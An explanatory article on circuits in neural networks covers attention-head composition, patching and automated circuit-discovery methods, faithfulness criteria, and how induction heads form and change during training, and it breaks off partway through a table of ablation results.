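# Circuits in neural networks: how they form during training and how they combine

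## What a circuit is and how researchers look for one

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the method by which the trained network recognises a dog or completes a sentence, and inspecting a few billion weights does not reveal it. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, meaning a set of components and the connections between them, that carries out a function people can name, such as copying a word that followed the same context earlier. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms trained networks run. Much of the research on circuits concerns how they form during training and how small ones combine into larger ones.

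### Origins in image models

The general idea is fairly old. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to work from the early 1990s that extracted simple state machines from small recurrent networks. The current use of the word "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks are built from features, which are directions in a layer's activity that stand for a recognisable property such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that weights join features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Some of their circuits can be read from the weights. For example, the weights from an early curve detector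 to a later one are arranged in the shape of the curve. Another circuit keeps left-facing and right-facing dog heads on two pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them into a detector that responds to both. A third detects cars from windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement they named superposition. They acknowledged that their evidence for universality was only anecdotal, mainly that curve detectors and one other low-level feature appeared repeatedly in different vision networks.

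### Inside a transformer

Language models have a different architecture, the transformer, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, carried the idea over to it. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From there on every position in the text has its own running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

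xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + yₙ

Here xₙ is the stream before layer n and yₙ is that layer's output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities for the next token.

Since layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. A component in layer 9 can therefore directly use what a component in layer 2 wrote. The graph that researchers search is so large because it has a connection from each component to all later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of the early circuit work, has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in it.

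The components are of two kinds. An MLP block consists of many neurons and processes every position separately. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Leaving out some normalisation, its work at position i comes down to two formulas:

output at i = W_OV · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and the softmax function makes these shares add up to one. The matrix W_QK determines where the head attends. It compares a query computed from the current position with a key computed from each earlier one, and a better match gets more attention. The matrix W_OV determines what the head copies. It converts the content at the attended position, called the value, into the form that the head writes to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are completely separable,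 so researchers can study each matrix by itself. They made much less progress with MLP blocks and mostly worked with models that have none, which they called "a major weakness" of the work. This is partly why circuit research still focuses more on heads.

An attention head uses only a small part of the residual stream, typically 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily share the stream without affecting each other. When a later head reads what an earlier one wrote, the two compose, which can happen through the later head's key, query or value.

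In K-composition, an earlier head's output helps determine a later head's keys. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an earlier head adds information at the position of "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", a later head looks for a position with that information, so it attends to "Potter" and can then copy it as the prediction. Together, these two heads form the induction head circuit.

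In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so changes where the later head attends. For example, in the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet", one head might write at "cabinet" that this noun follows a preposition and so is probably not the subject. A later head's query at the same position would then direct its attention further back.

V-composition changes what information the later head copies. One head could copy the information "plural" from "keys" to "on", and a second could copy it from "on" to "cabinet". Elhage and colleagues note that two successive copying steps are equivalent to one longer step, so a V-composed pair behaves like one extra "virtual" head. Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced to a single head in this way, because they change where the later head attends.

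The two examples with the keys are made up, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found real cases of all three kinds in a GPT-2 small circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The meaning of "circuit" had also shifted since 2020. The nodes in this circuit are whole attention heads, a coarser unit than the features Olah and colleagues used, and most later work on language models also uses the coarser unit.

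### Ablation and patching

A connection in the graph means only that one component could influence another. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". The difference p(are) − p(is) measures how strongly the model favours the verb that fits the clean prompt. Researchers might suspect that a head attending from "cabinet" back to "keys" carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

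Ablation removes the head's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but the head may never produce that value. Later components may rely on its average output as a constant, so zeroing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to singular and plural. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced each output with its mean over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. If every reference sentence had a plural subject, the mean would still encode "plural" and the ablation would remove nothing of interest. Another option is resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt, so the inserted value is always one the model actually produces.

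Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen other prompt. Researchers run the model on "The key on the cabinet", store the head's output, then run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the model's preference shifts from "are" towards "is", the head was carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or something that depends on it. The prompts differ in only one letter, so what they share (the preposition, the cabinet, the need for a verb) cannot explain the shift. Researchers can also put the head's output from the clean run ("keys") into the corrupted run ("key") to see whether the preference for "are" returns. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that restoring the behaviour this way shows that the component is sufficient to restore it,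 while breaking the behaviour in a clean run shows that the component is necessary.

Patching a head changes its output for everything downstream at once, so it cannot show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. This method sends the corrupted output only along chosen connections, for instance into the query of one later head, while all other components still receive the clean output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and turned it into a quantitative test. A researcher declares which paths matter, feeds a different input to all the rest, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives. The paper applied this test to the simplest account of the induction head in a two-layer model. On a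 scale where 0 per cent is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, the account explained 28.2 per cent of the effect. A revised version, with more routes through the first layer, reached 48.6 per cent. An account can therefore name the right heads and still leave out about half of what passes between them. The test also shows only which paths matter on a given set of texts, not what those paths compute.

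### Automatic searches

Finding a circuit by hand takes months of patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers usually do it. They choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric for it, decide how finely to divide up the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge (a connection in the graph), it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a set threshold, it permanently deletes the edge.

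In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a year later than 1517. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. However, its results depended on the corrupted prompts, the metric and, in one case, the order in which it visited the edges. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, although zeroing seems the worst kind of ablation in theory.

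ACDC is also slow, since each edge requires a fresh run of the model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from calculus. If z is the clean value on an edge and z′ the corrupted one, then

effect of corrupting the edge ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss on the task changes as the input to the receiving component changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield a score for every edge in the graph. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method, edge attribution patching or EAP, which simply keeps the edges with the highest scores. Averaged over three tasks it recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC. Oddly, the scores themselves were poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, estimated and true effects correlated weakly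 (R² = 0.27), so EAP seems to owe its success to a rough sorting of edges more than to accurate measurement.

EAP can misjudge an edge's effect because it uses the slope of the loss at only one point, and the slope can change between the clean and corrupted values. Syed and colleagues found edges whose effect it overstated. Hanna and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which EAP rates an important edge at nearly zero because the slope is flat at the clean value, even though the loss changes a good deal on the way to the corrupted one. Their variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts; five were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's did.

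All these scores rate edges one at a time, but some edges matter only in combination with others. Mask learning tries to address this by choosing all the edges together. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask value between 0 (corrupted value) and 1 (clean value). Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while shutting off a chosen fraction of edges, and at the end each mask is set to 0 or 1. On a varied version of the indirect object task, the resulting circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and matched the model equally well. The method also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, where 0.04 per cent of the model's 3.88 million edges were enough for a task with Boolean expressions. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution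 and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to remove some edges first, then mask learning to choose among the rest. The first cut is loose enough to keep heads that score low alone but work together with others.

Two circuits of such different sizes can match the model equally well. Either the larger one contains many unnecessary parts or the smaller one leaves out parts that the model uses, and a good match alone does not show which.

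### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(S) is the average score on the task after ablating everything outside a set of components S. For their task, the score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

Faithfulness asks that the circuit alone do about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Hanna and colleagues use a rescaled version that allows comparison between tasks:

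(m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the whole model's score on clean prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model's score on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted ones. If the model scores 0.8 on clean prompts and −0.6 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 0.6, the result is 1.2 / 1.4, or about 0.86, just above the 85 per cent that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. They also warn against judging a circuit by how many components it shares with one that people found by hand. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with hand-found circuits but still differed in faithfulness.

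A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and feed an OR, so the model gets the answer if either of them does. A researcher who finds C₁ and ablates the rest of the model sees perfect performance, so C₁ passes the test of faithfulness. But C₂ is just as much a part of how the model does the task, and disabling C₁ alone would not stop the behaviour.

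Completeness catches this. It asks that the circuit and the model stay alike when one removes the same parts from both. For every subset K of C,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small.

If C and K are both C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so it fails. The model still has C₂ and succeeds, and the large difference shows that C is incomplete. Testing every subset is impractical, since a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million of them. Researchers instead sample subsets or search for ones that produce a large difference, so a circuit that passes may still fail on a subset nobody tried.

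Minimality guards against padding. For each part v of the circuit there should be some set K of other parts such that

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

The OR example shows why the set K is needed. Let C now be C₁ and C₂ together. Removing one part of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works, so the part would seem useless if tested alone. Once C₂ is removed (so K = C₂), removing the same part destroys the performance, which shows that the part is needed, but only when C₂ is absent.

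### The pipeline picture

The way attention heads compose suggests that a model handles a longer task as a pipeline, in ordered stages that are each carried out by a distinct part, which passes its result to the next. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 looks much like this. Kendiukhov states a version for training, in which complex abilities come from composing simpler ones and simple circuits form before complex ones.

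Experiments can test this picture of a circuit. It requires distinct parts, so ablating the part for one stage should disrupt that stage and leave unrelated abilities intact. A head that serves several stages at once would be evidence against it, and so would features in superposition, such as the car features that InceptionV1 stores in neurons that also detect dogs. The set of parts should also be stable and unique, so researchers should find much the same components when they change the prompt wording, the type of ablation or the search method. If two circuits with few edges in common are equally faithful, there is little reason to call either one the mechanism.

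Finding an intermediate result in the residual stream is weak evidence that one part of the model hands it over to another, because information can sit there unused. A better test is to patch in the intermediate result from a different prompt and see whether the final answer changes to fit. In the sentence about the keys, replacing "plural" with "singular" at the point of hand-over should turn "are" into "is". If the answer doesn't change, the model got it by some other route, perhaps by several rough methods running in parallel.

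Researchers can also check a proposed circuit against a model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training. A head that uses another head's output can't do its job until the other head works, so if the circuit is a pipeline, the earlier stage should appear in the checkpoints first. But the earlier stage may bring the model little benefit until a later stage uses its output, and in that case the two would have to develop together.

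## A two-head copying circuit and how it forms in small models

The induction circuit is the pair of attention heads that completed "Harry Potter" in the earlier example of K-composition. After a passage of the form A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, it makes B the likely next token. Elhage and colleagues first described it, in two-layer models. Because it has only two heads, it is convenient for studying how a circuit forms and whether its parts behave like the stages of a pipeline.

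### The mechanism, token by token

Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds only the vector of the token there (plus, in some models, a vector for its position). The stream at B contains no information about the A before it, so an attention head has nothing to match between B and the second A. One layer of ordinary attention is therefore not enough to do this copying.

The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, supplies the link by copying each token's identity into the next position. Let a and b be the vectors of A and B, and let P be this head's W_OV matrix. After the head has run, the stream at B is

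b + P · a

P writes the copy of a to a different subspace from b, so later heads can separately read that this token is B and that the previous token was A.

The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second A, and its query comes from a. At an earlier position j with token vector tⱼ, the stream now holds tⱼ + P · tⱼ₋₁. The induction head's W_QK matrix ignores tⱼ and reads the other term:

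score at j ≈ aᵀ · W_QK · P · tⱼ₋₁

Training shapes W_QK so that this product is large when the two tokens match and small when they differ. The score is then high only where the preceding token was A, so K-composition directs most of the attention to B. B's identity matters only in the last step, when the induction head's W_OV matrix reads b and raises the logit of B. If the text continues with B, the same two heads find what followed B last time, so they can repeat a whole passage.

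The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice, where memorising common word pairs would not help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

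The definition concerns behaviour, so more than one mechanism can satisfy it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a variant they call "pointer-arithmetic". The earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position, say 17, into the residual stream at the second A. The induction head then uses this position in its query (Q-composition), shifting it forward by one to attend to position 18, where B is. This works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained themselves do not add them, so those models could not have used this mechanism.

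### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training to study in-context learning. The term usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but they measured something broader: how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. Their score is the gap between the loss at the 500th token and the loss at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the gap was below 0.15 nats early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it does at position 50. For the large models, this rise came only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

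Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss curve also had a bump there, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. Most new abilities don't visibly change the loss, because it is an average over a huge variety of text. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions were the kind an induction circuit would produce. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

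All this is correlation, and something else that develops at the same time could explain it. Olsson and colleagues suggest one candidate themselves. Perhaps the models learn in this window how to make layers work together in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits. To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture. A head with a "smeared key" can mix the key at each position with the key at the position before:

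new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at B can now contain A without any help from a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models should show it sooner. Both happened. The experiment is good evidence that the models were waiting for a way to match on the preceding token. It is weaker evidence about what larger models do with that ability, since a smeared key would also help any other circuit that needs the preceding token.

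Ablation gave the firmest results. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning as measured by the score. Small models with MLP blocks also got worse, but there the ablation is harder to interpret, because in-context learning could come from heads and MLP blocks acting together. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as follows:

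| Claim | Small models, no MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | causal, strong | causal, strong | correlational and mechanistic, medium |
| Induction heads do most of it | causal, strong | causal, medium | correlational, medium |

In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled made-up lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads seem to match on meaning as well as on exact tokens, but a few examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context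 learning works this way. The steady score after the window does not prove that the mechanism stays the same, and in models with billions of parameters the heads that do induction can change during a long training run.

### Three subcircuits behind the sudden drop

The change is abrupt even though training adjusts the weights only slightly at each step. The usual guess was that this happens because the two heads are useless without each other and have to develop together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a task simple enough that a model could be trained on it in seven minutes on a laptop.

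The task uses Omniglot, a collection of images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model must give its label. In "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. The labels are reassigned in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. It first got stuck at 50 per cent accuracy, when it had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one. Then the loss fell suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The model also succeeded on characters it had not seen in training.

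A toy example in the same paper shows how a sudden drop can come from gradual learning. Suppose that a model has to learn three quantities, and its output depends on their product. With single numbers in place of the paper's vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

and the rate at which training pushes a upwards is

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9. When all three are untrained, their small values slow one another's growth, so the loss hardly changes for a long time. As they grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss drops. If b and c are fixed at their final values from the start, a improves smoothly, without a plateau.

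Singh and colleagues did the same to the induction circuit with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they hold part of the network's activity at what it would be if one step of the circuit already worked perfectly, and observe how the rest learns. Checkpoints from an ordinary run are not a substitute, because in them every part appears to improve suddenly, including the ones that would have learned smoothly if the others had already worked.

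They clamped the steps in turn, in a model with one working head in layer 2:

- With only the previous-token head's attention fixed, the loss curve was much the same as before, with its sudden drop.
- With everything the previous-token head does fixed, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With copying fixed, so that the model had to learn only how to find the right label, there was a short plateau and then a quick drop.
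- With the search for the right label fixed, so that the model had to learn only copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start.
- With both copying and the previous-token head fixed, so that only the induction head's matching was left to learn, the curve was again close to smooth.

They concluded from this that three subcircuits interact to cause the sudden drop. One attends to the previous token and carries it forward, one matches the induction head's query to the right key, and one copies the attended label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and mostly treated copying as easy.

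Experiments that varied the data support this division. With more kinds of characters, the loss dropped later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn while copying had not. With more labels, the loss also dropped later, but this time copying was slower to learn and matching was unaffected. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way, though they did not train one to check.

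### Spare heads and shared wiring

The three subcircuits do separate jobs, but the trained model did not have a single head for each job. All eight heads in layer 2 behaved like induction heads to some degree. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and ablating any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues ablated the other seven heads instead, the strongest alone still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and those seven together did about as well without it. The heads' contributions add up to more than the task needs, so the small effect of ablating one head does not show that the head is unimportant.

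The spare heads seem to help during training. Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times, each time with a different layer-2 head as the only one active in that layer from the start. Every version learned the task, but more slowly than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the one that emerged first and became strongest in the full model, which fits the idea that the heads that can reduce the loss fastest emerge first. The other heads emerged in a different order than the single-head runs would predict, so the heads must also affect one another.

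Layer 1 had three previous-token heads. Each alone could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, so the connections between the layers are many-to-many. The "two-head circuit" is the smallest version of the mechanism, and a trained model may contain several overlapping copies.

The circuit also depends on which subspace the first head writes to, so two previous-token heads that do the same job are not necessarily interchangeable. Singh and colleagues froze layer 1 of a fully trained model and trained a new layer 2 on top of it. The new layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random starting weights than when layer 1 came from different ones. Every version of layer 1 carried the previous token forward, but each wrote it into a different subspace, which the new layer 2 had to learn to read.

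Heads that do the same job can also form at different times. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model without MLP blocks on ordinary text and code. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, estimates how precisely training has fixed the weights of one component. For a head, it roughly measures how much the loss rises when that head's weights are changed slightly at random and all other weights stay fixed. A head scores low if its weights can change considerably without raising the loss much. The estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely halfway through training, so the study relies more on the ranking of heads and the shape of the curves than on exact values.

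The model had two induction heads. On code, one head's curve peaked several thousand steps later than the other's, in a run of about 50,000 steps. Ablating either head confirmed this gap, because in-context learning then improved at about the time the remaining head formed. The apparent single transition in this model's overall score was therefore at least two transitions. The later head also seemed to specialise in patterns common in code, such as repeated punctuation.

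The previous-token heads formed at an earlier stage of training than either induction head. The pipeline picture predicts this order, but the order does not always hold.

### A proof that follows nineteen numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem enough to prove how training proceeds. Their model receives N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items, labels and positions are all random vectors of length D, redrawn for each sequence.

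The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer, and no MLP blocks. Each head uses a single matrix for W_QK and has no W_OV. Its output is concatenated with the existing stream instead of added to it, so the two don't overlap. The model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64, but during training they move in only 19 dimensions, regardless of D.

The reason is symmetry. The data are isotropic, meaning that if one rotates all the item vectors together, the resulting sequences are exactly as likely as the originals. The same goes for labels and positions. No direction in the space of items is special, so the average gradient cannot favour one. For a block of weights G that compares items with items, this means that

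E · G · Eᵀ = G for every rotation or reflection E.

Very few matrices satisfy this. If E reverses the sign of one coordinate, every off-diagonal entry involving that coordinate changes sign but must also stay the same, so it must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, their diagonal entries swap too, so these must be equal. G is therefore a single number times the identity matrix, which reduces D² weights to one. Blocks that compare positions can also contain a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's, which adds a second number. Other blocks must be zero. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

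When the weights have this form, the gradient does too, so each training step preserves it. Weights of zero have this form, so a model that starts from zero keeps it throughout training. The proof also assumes that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, with no sampling noise. Muşat and colleagues checked the result with ordinary noisy training, and the final weights had the predicted structure.

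Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make an induction head. One, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. Another, β, makes the query attend to the label whose retrieved item matches the query. The last, γ, sends the label found by the second layer to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly faster, so it did not need the other 16 to form. The three also correspond closely to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues had found by clamping, a quite different method.

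γ emerges first, then β, then α, which is the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. This is possible because an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly, so it already passes on an average of everything it can attend to.

While both heads are untrained, the second layer retrieves a roughly even average of all the items and labels in the context, in which the right label has a weight of about 1/N. Passing this average to the output is slightly better than outputting nothing, so γ grows at a rate proportional to 1/N.

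β grows next. The first layer is still averaging, but because tokens can only attend backwards, an item has a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later one. Each label therefore carries a weak signal of its item, which is enough for the second layer to start matching. The signal's strength and the second layer's attention to any one label are both about 1/N, so the gradient on β is proportional to 1/N².

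Once β and γ have emerged, a sharper first layer immediately improves the answer, so α emerges soon after. The time until γ emerges grows in proportion to N, while the time until the whole induction head forms grows with N². For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore requires about four times as much training.

The timing proof needs more assumptions than the proof about 19 dimensions. It assumes that only α, β and γ change, that all input vectors are orthogonal to one another, that training is continuous, and that the query is always about the last pair. In simulations, the time to emergence approached the predicted quadratic curve.

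This order shows that the earlier stage of a circuit does not have to form first. In the text-trained model, previous-token heads did come before induction heads, probably because the tasks differ. In ordinary text, knowing the previous word helps to predict the next one, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that their previous-token heads predicted common word sequences before taking on their later role. In the item-and-label task, a previous-token head is useful only for supplying the induction head's input. Which part forms first seems to depend on what improves predictions by itself on the given data, so checkpoints alone cannot show which part feeds into the other.

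### When several induction circuits are possible

An induction circuit can form in only one place in a two-layer model with one head per layer, but in more than one place in a three-layer model. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies the three-layer case by extending the same symmetry argument to a wider class of tasks and to deeper models that have several heads and add outputs to the residual stream in the usual way. The argument still assumes that token and position vectors are at right angles and that each head's W_OV matrix is fixed. The paper proves that a model which starts with the simple structure keeps it. In experiments, other models also move towards this structure, but this has not yet been proved.

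A circuit that copies from the context may also have to compete with plain memory. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan" in the training data, a model can store the pair in its weights. In the two-layer experiments, this memorised route formed first and then slowed the induction circuit down, because examples that the model already gets right produce almost no gradient. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and v the share of the remaining queries for which the usual partner is wrong. The gradient that reaches the induction circuit then shrinks to about

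r + (1 − r) · v

of its original size. With r and v both at 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent. Repetition works the other way. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large. Text in which rare words appear in clusters should therefore favour copying over memory.

In the three-layer experiment, every token was rare and memory did not help. The previous-token head and the induction head could be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The researchers varied how strongly layer 2 initially matched on what layer 1 writes, and how strongly layer 3 initially matched on what layer 2 writes. All other strengths began at zero. They trained several thousand models and determined which circuit had won in each by keeping the weights of only one circuit at a time and comparing the losses.

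Whether a circuit won seemed to depend partly on the starting strength of parts it does not use. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching strength started high. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a high starting value for matching between layers 1 and 2, which it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both matching strengths to start high, although only one of them belongs to it.

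The likely explanation is that some of the circuits share a part. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same layers for different jobs, so it competes with both. If it starts strongly, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, letting the one in layers 1 and 2 win. The map of winners fits this explanation, since a small change in the starting values could flip the result between competing circuits, while the border between the two cooperating ones was gradual. The training curves of twelve runs also seem to fit, but the researchers offer the explanation tentatively. These circuits solve the task equally well and differ only in their location, whereas work on modular addition has studied competition between unequal circuits, where the more efficient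 one can win in the end.

The same paper also looked at a task that needs two lookups. In the text B C … A B … A, the model has to go from A to B, then from B to C, and answer C. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models and removed every direction in the weights that the models didn't need. In one of the resulting circuits, two later heads use the output of a previous-token head in layer 1. At the position of B in "A B", the layer 2 head finds the earlier B and copies the C that follows it. At the final A, the layer 3 head finds the B in "A B" and copies the C now stored there. This is V-composition, and the lookup from B to C happens before the lookup from A to B.

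The four parts of that circuit alone gave the right answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the whole model. Adding one direction that is not part of the textbook mechanism raised the circuit's accuracy to 84 per cent. In the other model, the four basic parts reached 59 per cent, and adding three extra directions raised that to 92 per cent. The extra directions seem to reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that treats each head as one unit would have missed them because they are patterns inside the heads' weights.

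## Copying circuits over the full training of billion-parameter models

Most experiments on how induction heads form used small models and short training runs. Larger language models keep training for hundreds of billions of tokens after the circuit first appears, and different heads may do the copying by the end. Researchers can check this in models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training.

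### Heads that join and leave the circuit

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three such models at up to ten checkpoints each. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE 1B-7B on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many alternative MLP blocks and only a few run for each token. It therefore uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

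To find induction heads, Xu gave each model 2,000 random sequences in which a pair of tokens, A B, appears once and A then appears again. A head passed the screen if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if the head attended to all tokens equally. The same sequences reveal duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, and attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy, and it usually attends to the first token.

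The first induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2 per cent of training in all three models. They passed at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, and OLMoE already had some at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion. The onset is often hard to date because the first checkpoint comes too late. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, considered Pythia the only model family with early enough checkpoints.

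The set of heads then changed. Xu compared the heads that passed the screen at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the last checkpoint. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu made the screen looser or stricter. OLMo lost no heads, so its low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined later. Pythia and OLMoE also gained heads but lost some of their strongest early ones.

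One of the heads that OLMoE lost is L6H1 (head 1 in layer 6). At 20 billion tokens it gave B 156 times the attention of an even spread. By the end of training this had fallen to about 1, no better than an even spread, and the head attended from the second A to the first A instead. It had become a duplicate-token head. Another early induction head, L10H2, became an attention sink. Xu ablated both in the final model, along with a head that had been a duplicate-token head throughout and the three induction heads that Pythia lost:

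| Ablated at the end of training | Early role | Final role | Change in copying accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE L6H1 | induction | duplicate token | −3.1 |
| OLMoE L10H2 | induction | attention sink | −0.3 |
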